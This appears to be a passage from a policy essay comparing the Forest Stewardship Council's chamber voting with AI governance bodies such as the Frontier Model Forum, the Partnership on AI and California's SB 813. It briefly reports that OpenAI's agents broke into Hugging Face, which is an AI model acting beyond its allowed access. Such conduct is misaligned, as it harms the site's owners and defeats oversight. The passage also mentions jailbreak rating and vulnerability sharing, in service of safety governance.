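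The economic chamber therefore did not veto this reform. NGOs won the vote easily, but the motion only called for an inquiry. A proposal to make FSC hire the auditors would have forced members to decide who would pay and whether companies could reject an auditor, and it would probably have lost some of the 65% support among businesses. The compromise that got the motion passed postponed these hard decisions.

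NGOs had mixed interests too. The Rainforest Alliance earned money from audits, and the Soil Association, an environmental member, owns a certification company. Voting by chamber works best when the members of each chamber have similar interests, but audit income gives some NGOs a financial interest that others in their chamber don't share.

FSC has since concentrated on rules for certifiers. FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025) covers a draft with an annex on avoiding conflicts of interest. That year, FSC also ran a campaign to help certifiers find more auditors. A shortage of auditors would make it harder to replace any certifier that left in protest at stricter rules.

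### How scholars and defenders interpret FSC's record

*The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Moog, Spicer and Böhm, 2015) described the pressures on NGOs three years before Greenpeace International left FSC. It credits FSC with getting different sectors to agree on forestry standards, but argues that FSC failed to transform commercial forestry or stop tropical deforestation. It also argues that market forces and companies' greater resources limit what NGOs can achieve in such bodies. This can lead NGOs to leave, which damages the organisation's legitimacy.

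The first part of this argument fits the evidence well. SCA could turn to PEFC, and the threat of losing certified forest in the Congo Basin helped to end the fixed thresholds for intact forest. The claim about legitimacy is harder to confirm. Buyers, at least, do not seem to have abandoned the label. FSC had just over 33,000 chain-of-custody certificates when Greenpeace International left and has about twice as many now. Certified forest has shrunk from almost 200 million hectares, but much of that decline came from the loss of Russia.

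*NGO Power in Global Social and Environmental Standard-Setting* (Boström and Tamm Hallström, 2010) gives NGOs more credit, finding that they can draw power from their moral standing, knowledge, networks and ability to monitor companies, but have difficulty sustaining it. FERN's worry that FSC's failures were damaging FERN's own reputation shows this difficulty, because an NGO loses some of its moral standing each time it defends a label that later goes to a badly managed forest.

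A broader criticism came from MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent about a decade studying initiatives that bring companies and NGOs together. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which covers 40 of them, concludes that they are poor at holding companies accountable and protecting people from abuse, though they can be useful for dialogue. Greenpeace Canada stayed in FSC partly because it valued having a place to negotiate, which is consistent with that conclusion. But it also thought certification helped to protect Indigenous rights in Canada, so the report's general verdict may be too harsh for some countries.

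FSC's defenders consider its voting system an advantage. *FSC Governance Review 2.0* (Reinhardt 2019) drew on surveys and interviews with more than 2,000 stakeholders in 2018, the year Greenpeace International left. It found that the three chambers were FSC's main strength because they made it more credible than its competitors. The responses are useful evidence about FSC's reputation, but people who had already given up on FSC were probably less likely to take part. The responses also cannot establish whether certification changed any forests.

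The evidence on FSC's record in the Congo Basin is mixed. Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, defended that record by citing a 2014 study by the research centre CIFOR, according to CIFOR's *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*. Mongabay reports a 2020 study that found FSC certification had no additional effect on deforestation where a logging concession already had a management plan. The study acknowledges that certified companies might be more likely to follow their plans. Deforestation is also only one of the harms FSC is supposed to prevent.

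The departures only partly support the claim that NGOs were powerless. FERN, SSNC and Greenpeace signed the same criticisms in 2008 and worked under the same voting system, yet only FERN had left the international body by the end of 2011. Their different choices reflect disagreements about carbon offsets, whether a flawed label is better than none, and how much an NGO can achieve from outside.

The vote on public maps, in which the economic chamber overrode large majorities in both NGO chambers, is much better evidence that NGOs lack power. Greenpeace International's other main complaint was weak protection in badly governed countries, which even winning a vote might not have fixed. Members can require a company to protect a forest, but they still depend on an auditor paid by that company to report any failure to do so.

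## How the Frontier Model Forum and other AI industry bodies are governed

The Frontier Model Forum is an imperfect counterpart to FSC because it does not certify anyone. It has no auditors or label, and companies do not need its permission to release an AI model. It does roughly what FSC's members and working groups do when they discuss good practice, but all its members are companies.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It focuses on severe risks from frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. Unlike an American charity, which has to serve the public, such an association exists to serve its members' common interests. The Forum nevertheless describes its work as a public benefit and says it does not lobby.

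### Who can join and who pays

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, members must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must have a track record on safety. They also commit to take part in and help fund the Forum's activities for at least three years.

The capability test is looser than it sounds, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company whose model beats everything that was widely available in December 2025 would pass the test in December 2026, even if several newer models were much better. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more of those who could contribute. Companies outside the United States could presumably meet it, but all the members so far are American.

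The safety test is more detailed. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It also needs a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment, but the criteria do not define when a member must delay or suspend deployment.

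The Frontier Model Forum appears to have six members in late 2026: its four founders, plus Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names a director from each of the six. In August 2026, the Forum's home page listed only the founders, but this is weak evidence that Amazon or Meta has left, since the Forum had announced no departures.

Companies that want to join can write to the Forum, but it does not explain publicly who decides on applications or by what majority. The board probably decides. FSC, by contrast, lets its members object to applicants.

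Member fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. An equal split of the 2025 total among the six companies would be $500,000 each, but the Forum gives no breakdown by company. Unlike FSC's certificate holders, the companies that fund the Forum also fill its whole board.

### Six directors and an unknown voting rule

Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, and an operating board of representatives from its member companies oversees it. In December 2025, the board had six directors, one from each company. Four of them had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. Anthropic's director, for example, was its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's was its head of national security policy.

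Outsiders can learn little about how the Frontier Model Forum makes decisions. The founders said in 2023 that they would draw up a charter, but the Forum's public account of its governance does not specify a quorum, a required majority, or whether the companies have equal votes.

If the six companies have equal votes, each has 16.7% of the total, as much as an entire sub-chamber in FSC. Under a simple majority, four companies could approve a report over the objections of the other two, and three could block it. If the board requires unanimity, a single company could stop a recommendation that its own practices do not meet. When the Forum publishes a cautious recommendation, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six companies wanted caution or one insisted on it. FSC, by contrast, published chamber totals for 2017 that showed who had defeated the compulsory maps.

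### The advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised outsiders a role. Its July 2023 launch statement, *Our purpose*, said the Forum would set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise in October 2023, with the same timetable. In 2024, the Forum still said on its website that a global advisory board, including leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work.

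The Forum almost certainly never appointed this advisory board. Its December 2025 annual report names the six company directors and no advisers. The current description of its governance keeps the sentence about the operating board but omits the one about the advisory board. The news items on the Forum's *Publications* page cover events as minor as joining a government consortium, but none announces the advisory board's appointment. None announces that the Forum has abandoned the idea either, so the companies may have let it lapse.

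Like FSC's Indigenous committee, the advisers would not have had a vote. But a board that published its recommendations would have let outsiders see which ones the companies rejected.

### What the Forum produces

By September 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. They mostly describe what its members do or think companies should do. For example, a brief from May 2025 reports an emerging industry consensus on biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model is capable enough in biology to need further tests or stronger safeguards. One technical report gives guidance on third-party assessments, and companies that may be assessed this way helped write it.

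In November 2026, the Forum introduced a system for rating jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* calls it a preliminary way to compare the risks from jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum hopes security researchers and policymakers will also use the framework. If they do, six companies will have set a standard used by many people who had no vote on it.

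Outsiders take part in the Forum's work as experts and grant recipients. Its working group on AI and biology, for example, includes external biosafety experts as well as company staff. The Forum lists five responses to US government consultations, and in June 2026 it testified at a congressional hearing on AI security. It lists no public consultations on its own drafts, whereas FSC routinely holds them.

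Whether this counts as lobbying depends on the definition. When the Forum began, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying (Confino, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). The Forum clearly uses a narrower definition. Fagan thought it was up to policymakers, not the companies, to prevent undue influence.

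The Forum supports independent research mainly through the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million fund in late 2023. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with text and images that the non-profit SecureBio uses to test whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research.

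An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. This removed an intermediary between the AI companies and researchers whose results might embarrass them. An advisory board would have been particularly useful here, although the change does not show that the companies have steered the grants.

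### What members have to do

Members have made at least one formal agreement with each other. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about three kinds of problem, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page and the annual report:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model
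- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or acting autonomously

The annual report lists these categories without specifying whether a company must disclose a problem, or how quickly. A duty to report every serious jailbreak within two days would constrain companies much more than permission to report one, although permission could still help if the companies trust each other.

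Nothing public suggests that members have to follow the Forum's briefs and reports. The admission criteria require a safety process, but the Forum has no public procedure for checking that members still have one or for expelling those that don't. A member that ignores a recommendation has no certificate to lose and seems to risk, at most, embarrassment in front of its competitors.

### The case for keeping it to members

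The best argument for a members-only body is that some of what it discusses is dangerous. If one company finds a way around another's safeguards, it needs to warn that company before attackers find out. Suppose each organisation that receives such a warning has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% if six organisations receive it and about 45% if 60 do. FSC's environmental chamber alone has 103 organisations, so it would be reckless for an AI body with a membership that large to warn every voting member.

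This is a good reason to limit who sees the warning, but a weaker reason to limit who votes. An NGO director need not see any jailbreaks to help decide that members must report serious ones within two days. The Forum's reporting tiers for biological safety tests, published in March 2025, separate what companies should tell the public, what they should share only within trusted expert networks and what they should keep private. Regulators and academic researchers can already get the Virology Capabilities Test, though the material is sensitive. But the companies currently set the boundaries between the tiers.

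The Forum also has the advantage of speed. It published eight briefs, reports and research updates in the first seven months of 2026, whereas FSC's members usually wait three years for their next Assembly. An AI model may be out of date after a year, so a standard that took as long as FSC's volume tracking would be nearly useless.

But the Forum's publications are easier to agree on because they bind nobody. The companies took 20 months from the Forum's launch to reach an information-sharing agreement, which required more of them, even though sharing information was one of the Forum's original aims. That is quicker than most FSC reforms, but not fast for so few companies.

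The companies also know things that outsiders don't. Fagan called this an information asymmetry, because only insiders know exactly how a developer built a model and what data it used. He expected regulators to always be behind. An NGO without that knowledge might insist on an expensive test that measures very little.

This argument works better for the technical working groups than for the board, where policy staff outnumber technical staff, judging by their titles. But the groups already rely on outside experts, and SecureBio designed a test that the companies use. Expertise can also become an excuse for giving only companies a vote. Forest companies knew much more than NGOs about their own costs and logging methods, yet FSC's founders gave NGOs votes too.

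A more practical argument is that the companies might not otherwise take part. They can leave a voluntary body at any time, and a company that expects campaigners to publicize its safety problems will probably stop reporting them. FSC could offer companies a label that their customers asked for, whereas the Forum offers better information about threats, which companies could also exchange privately.

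### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, including within a members-only industry body. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is relatively safe because it does not fix a price or a release date. Agreeing to delay model releases would be much riskier.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an allegedly illegal agreement to slow AI development. The subscribers argue that slower development would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are founders of the Forum, but the Forum is not a named defendant.

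Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed the same day. The lawsuit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

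The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their argument is about governance as much as subscription prices, since their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could "spin out of human control" if safety depended on private agreements between powerful companies.

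Statements of support on social media are weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract. A recorded vote by the Forum's directors to delay new models would be much stronger evidence than such statements. Antitrust law therefore gives the companies a reason to keep the Forum's guidance voluntary, even if some of them would like binding rules. Adding NGOs to the board would not by itself remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would still be agreeing with each other.

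Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin the work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would do more than the Forum. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. They are modelling it on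 FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.

Those functions would make the new organisation much more like FSC than the Forum is. Its enforcement powers are still unknown, and the companies had not settled who could join, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting. The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worries.

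### The Partnership on AI

Non-profits already hold half the board seats at another AI body, the Partnership on AI (PAI). Technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions founded PAI in 2016 to work out how AI could benefit society. It is legally a charity, and it covers a much broader range of issues than the Forum. For example, it has opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

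| | Frontier Model Forum | PAI | FSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six AI companies | More than 100 companies, non-profits and academic institutions | About 1,280 companies, non-profits and individuals |
| Companies' share of the board | All | Half | A third |
| Main income | Member fees | Donations from companies and philanthropies | Fees linked to certificates |
| Who decides what it recommends or requires | Not public | PAI itself, with contributions from partners | Members, through chamber votes, and the board |

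The first board of the Partnership on AI (PAI) had six directors from companies and six from non-profits, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page. Google and DeepMind shared a seat. PAI does not publish how many votes a decision needs. If it needed seven of the twelve, each group could block a decision by voting together but could not pass one without a vote from the other.

The non-profits' half of PAI's board has some power, because directors approve new partners and the overall research strategy. But directors do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this keeps directors from dictating its findings, even when those findings conflict with the founding companies' commercial interests. The same rule stops non-profit directors from insisting on a strict recommendation. PAI also only makes recommendations, so a company can ignore any it dislikes.

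Access Now, an NGO that campaigns for digital rights, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 13 October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said it had learned from its conversations there but found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It also said that PAI had not influenced the attitude of its member companies.

Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied that PAI worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. VentureBeat also noted that PAI rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Outsiders therefore had little chance of checking who was right. Greenpeace International could point to motions that companies had voted down before it left FSC, but Access Now had no such record.

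The Partnership on AI (PAI) has since opened its board to companies other than its founders and planned to expand it to 18 members over three years, according to its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The bylaws still guarantee a balance between companies and "public benefit" organisations, but the second group includes universities and public bodies, so campaigning NGOs could hold far fewer than half the seats.

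In 2026, the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, to succeed Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair. The new vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. Another group of new directors included people with expertise in workers' rights.

The board is now larger and probably less dependent on the large technology companies. This does not answer Access Now's main complaint, which was that PAI did not change what companies did. NGOs and other non-profits already had half the seats when Access Now left. Answering the complaint would take an example of a company that dropped a product or tightened a policy because of PAI's advice.

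## What chamber voting would change in a frontier AI body

Suppose a body that sets safety rules for frontier AI has three equal chambers: one for companies, one for public-interest organisations such as NGOs, and one for groups that AI affects, such as workers and patients. Each chamber has 20 organisations with equal votes and is not split between North and South. Under FSC's rule, a motion needs more than half the vote in every chamber and two thirds overall.

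A motion to require outside testing before every release wins 19 public-interest votes (95%), 18 votes from affected groups (90%) and nine company votes (45%). It fails despite winning 76.7% of the vote overall, because it lacks a majority of the company votes. Two more company votes would have passed it.

The companies then propose a weaker standard, under which each developer tests its own models and publishes a summary. The table shows two possible results and what would happen under other voting rules.

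| Motion | Companies | Public interest | Affected groups | FSC's rule | Two thirds overall | Two of three chambers | Companies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside testing | 45% | 95% | 90% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Weak standard, some NGO support | 90% | 70% | 45% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weak standard, little NGO support | 90% | 40% | 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

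FSC's rule would stop companies from adopting a weak standard alone, but it would not let civil society impose a strict one. Civil society could do that with one ally if a standard needed approval from only two of the three chambers. The *Box Commons Governance Framework* (2026), a draft by the entrepreneur Brice Love for an organisation that would set standards for certifying AI systems, copies FSC's equal chambers, with academics as the third, but requires only two to approve a standard. Under this rule, a requirement for outside testing could pass without a company majority. But companies could also pass a weak standard with only one ally, over the objections of the people it affects.

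FSC's NGOs could use their veto to defend the founding Principles and Criteria, but a new AI body would have no rules yet, so companies could keep the status quo by voting no. The draft's expiry rule withdraws any standard that members do not revise or reaffirm within three years. If this rule were combined with FSC's vetoes, companies could also get rid of a strict standard by refusing to renew it.

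### Why a company would join

FSC could attract companies because retailers wanted its label. A Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) paper explores similar certification for AI, inspired by Fairtrade. Ordinary users seem unlikely to create enough demand for an AI label. A firm that wants one of the most capable AI models also has only a few suppliers, whereas a furniture maker can buy much the same plank from many sawmills. Governments, insurers and large business customers could probably put more pressure on developers than ordinary users could.

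The law could also make a certificate valuable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving developers who opt into certification some protection from lawsuits as long as they follow the rules. Under this proposal, the government would license several competing certification bodies. Competition might produce better tests, but a developer could also choose the most lenient body, much as forest companies can choose PEFC over FSC.

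Demand for safety audits may now come from the US government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers will then need auditors whether or not their customers care, and somebody will have to decide what the auditors check.

Companies' reasons for joining also affect how much power they will share. In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Auld, Casovan and colleagues draw on the history of other private rules to distinguish three ways companies and NGOs can use private standards: to keep governments out, to push governments towards particular rules, or to show them what regulation could look like. They found that pushing governments was the main strategy for AI ethics standards, but expected AI failures and new demands for governance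 to disturb this pattern.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI reflects a quick change of strategy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but according to 李, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. A company that mainly wants to keep regulators away has a reason to offer NGOs seats, but much less reason to offer them a veto.

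*Design-by-Analogy* (Faveri and Auld, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in certification schemes from environmental protection, farming and banking. It compares the schemes' structures, functions and enforcement, including the power to suspend a certificate or expel a member. Enforcement matters to chamber voting because a vote for a strict rule achieves little if a company loses nothing by breaking it.

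### What an auditor could check

An auditor can easily check whether a developer gave an approved tester access to a model 30 days before release. Checking whether the model is safe is much harder, because tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. FSC has the same difficulty with its new rules on intact forest, which use evidence about wildlife instead of a percentage on a map.

An AI certificate would also go out of date faster than an FSC certificate, which lasts five years, because a developer can change a model within weeks. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill on private AI certification, required certifiers to specify which updates would need a new certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee still warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that no certification process could anticipate every risk from systems that keep changing.

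Auditors would depend on developers for access and computing power as well as fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A company could make a future investigation much harder by withholding such help, though this does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI. Chamber voting would not fix this dependence, so members would need a separate rule that guaranteed auditors access and funding.

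### Six companies or sixty

The example assumes 20 companies, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. If those six filled the company chamber, each would have 5.6% of the total vote, about 15 times the weight of any organisation in FSC. Any three of them could block a motion. If only the three companies planning the Standards Authority were members, two could block one. In FSC, blocking a motion takes at least 47 organisations.

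A frontier AI body would have so few companies that NGOs would have hardly anyone to win over. When FSC's economic chamber narrowly rejected volume tracking, supporters could look for votes among hundreds of retailers, manufacturers and forest owners. In a six-company chamber split three to three, they would have to persuade one of the three competitors that had voted no.

The chamber could also admit companies that buy and use AI. If 54 such companies joined the six developers, the developers would have 10% of the chamber's vote, and their customers could approve rules that every developer opposed. The Swedish forest company SCA made a similar complaint about FSC's economic chamber.

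A compromise would be to split the chamber's vote equally between developers and business customers, as FSC does with North and South. Six united developers could then block a motion, but if all the customers supported it, a yes vote from one developer would be enough to end the block.

Who counts as a developer would depend partly on the definition of frontier AI. 李 reports that the Standards Authority is not expected to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models at first, although it could later. Some people in the industry fear that its rules will become a barrier for companies that had no part in writing them.

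### Monthly models and secret results

Both the FSC's process and the one in the Box Commons draft would be too slow for deciding how to test a model due out next month. The FSC Assembly meets every three years, and the stages in the Box Commons draft add up to about 7 to 18 months for each standard.

Members could instead vote on lasting rules, such as whether every frontier model needs outside testing, and leave the choice of tests to a smaller board. That board could follow FSC's, where a decision needs votes from at least two directors in each chamber. NGOs would keep a veto over quick decisions, but only through a few people who would have to follow the technical work almost full time. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that large companies can afford full-time staff for standards work much more easily than small businesses and non-profits can.

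Confidential information is less of an obstacle, because voters rarely need to know how a dangerous method works. SB 813, now law, lets auditors redact their reports to the state to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, and keep the original for five years. Members of an AI body could vote on similarly redacted findings. But "trade secret" is a broad category, so a few trusted people from each chamber would need to check the originals for embarrassing results that companies had hidden.

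### Who would speak for everyone else

FSC can identify the people who live in or near a certified forest, but almost everyone could claim to be affected by AI, including people who never use it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that the public interest has no universal definition, so it matters who decides what counts and how people can challenge the decision. An affected-groups chamber would have to settle both questions before its first vote. Teachers, patients and people living near data centres might want very different rules, and a trade union might have more members than all the other groups together.

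The North–South split would be just as awkward. FSC sorts countries by income, so much would depend on how China was classified. If it counted as South, and a few Chinese developers were the only southern companies to join, they could block any motion by voting together. If it counted as North, the southern half might have many companies that use frontier AI and almost none that build it. It might make more sense to separate countries with frontier developers from countries without them, whose people have less influence over the companies through their own governments.

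NGOs' independence would need protection too. Many policy organisations take money from technology companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), for instance, argues for including civil society in AI standards. It discloses that Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its authors' conclusions. The organisation Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifiers that the original bill would have created.

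The Box Commons draft limits any one corporate sponsor to 25% of the budget, so four companies could still pay for everything. It also bars people from serving as directors if they earned more than $10,000 a year in consulting fees from a single AI company in the previous two years. Neither limit covers the finances of the NGOs that vote. In the example above, the weak standard had nine of the 20 votes from affected groups. If companies helped set up three friendly groups and the chamber admitted them, the standard would have 12 of 23 votes and the motion would pass.

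A ban on company money would reduce this risk, but it would exclude some useful organisations and leave others short of staff. The draft proposes paying civil society members for their time and travel from the common budget. This seems better than letting each company choose which NGOs to support.

### If a leading laboratory leaves

When a company leaves FSC, FSC's rules still cover the remaining companies' forests. Some AI rules would work the same way. If one developer abandoned a privacy standard, the other developers' customers would still benefit from it. But a single developer outside the system matters more for catastrophic risks.

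Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a rule requiring outside testing cuts this to 0.2%. The chance of at least one disaster falls from about 6% to 1.2%. If one developer leaves the body and stops testing, the chance rises to about 2%, so the rule is still well worth having. The result would be much worse if the developer that left had the most dangerous models, or if the others dropped the rule to keep up with it.

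Some large companies might never join. 李 reports that a White House plan for a public–private AI regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. NGOs in a voluntary body would therefore have to consider whether a strict rule would drive companies away, as FSC's environmental members already do.

Legislation could keep a developer under regulation even if it left the standards body. According to Hashim and colleagues, three federal proposals would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. If the regulator also required compliance with the body's standards, a developer that left would lose its vote but still have to follow them.

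### Who votes in the alternatives

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A certificate would have protected developers from most claims for injury or property damage. The bill reserved no votes for NGOs. Each regulatory organisation would have audited its own independence and how well it represented civil society.

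Business and consumer groups both opposed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, which worried that industry would have too small a role. Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the legal protection, and other advocacy groups also objected to giving public authority to private bodies. The bill's author agreed to weaken the protection so injured people could still win in court with evidence that the developer had been careless.

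Legislators later removed most of what had made the bill unusual. A state commission and "independent verification organizations" replaced the multistakeholder bodies, according to the summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In August 2026, further amendments dropped the commission and the plan for state safety standards, and the software industry group BSA welcomed their removal. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the governor signed it on 9 September.

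The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. The agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can consult civil society "as appropriate", but NGOs have no guaranteed place. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and an audit counts as evidence in court but does not settle the case.

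Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and NGOs, could comment on drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they did not vote. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the text and decided which comments to accept. This process avoided vetoes and took less than a year, but NGOs had no way to stop a change they disliked. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the legal duties that the code helps companies meet are compulsory.

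European standards committees vote mostly by country. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and national standards organisations vote on the final texts. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the European committee without a vote, or try to influence their country's position through its national committee. The work missed its original deadline of April 2025 even though NGOs had no veto.

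| Process | Who makes the final decision | What NGOs can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as introduced | Private certifiers chosen by the attorney general | Take part if a certifier includes them |
| SB 813 as passed | A state agency | Advise if consulted |
| EU code of practice | Expert chairs, then the Commission | Comment on drafts |
| European standards | National standards bodies | Join the discussions and lobby national committees |
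| FSC-style AI body | All three chambers | Propose, vote and block |

*From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* questions whether the EU's growing reliance on standards and voluntary codes can support democratic governance. Chambers would give NGOs more power than any of these processes does. But the EU code is based on a law that companies cannot vote down, which may be more useful to NGOs than a veto in a voluntary body.

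### Whether to adopt chambers

Supporters of chambers can point out how little power outsiders would have under the companies' own plans. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to which developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reports that the body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The people affected by the board's decisions could not vote it out, even if it were willing to criticise companies.

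*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Chambers would help with all three if the body published how each one voted. Outsiders could then see whether companies had blocked mandatory testing, and customers or legislators could respond. A members-only body could publish its votes too, but its companies would have little reason to put a proposal they all disliked on the agenda.

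Critics could reply that NGOs would lend their reputation to rules that companies had already weakened. FSC's history makes this a serious worry. NGOs in an AI body could leave in protest, but as in FSC, their departure might only make their chamber easier to persuade. They would have more leverage if they agreed on minimum rules before joining, while the companies still needed their endorsement.

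Another objection is that elected governments have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. NGOs choose their own leaders, and three equal chambers are not a democratic electorate. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) nevertheless defend private standards from open, multistakeholder processes as the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. Private standards also need not replace government. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that industry funds FINRA, the brokerage regulator Hassabis took as his model, but a federal agency supervises it. Stan says the Standards Authority would borrow from FINRA without that supervision.

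Chambers would work best under a public regulator that could require testing and block a dangerous model. Members could then negotiate what the tests should cover, who may carry them out and which results to publish. They should not vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, because competitors would have a commercial interest in the outcome and NGOs might lack the evidence to judge.

Deadlock would still be a danger, especially since delay would suit any developer that preferred no rule. Greenpeace's 2014 motion on intact forest offers a partial solution, because it imposed a strict limit wherever national groups failed to agree on a standard in time. An AI body could require outside testing of every frontier model until all three chambers approved something else. Companies would then have a reason to negotiate quickly. But they would have to accept this default when they joined,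 and they would probably do so only if they expected the government to impose something similar.
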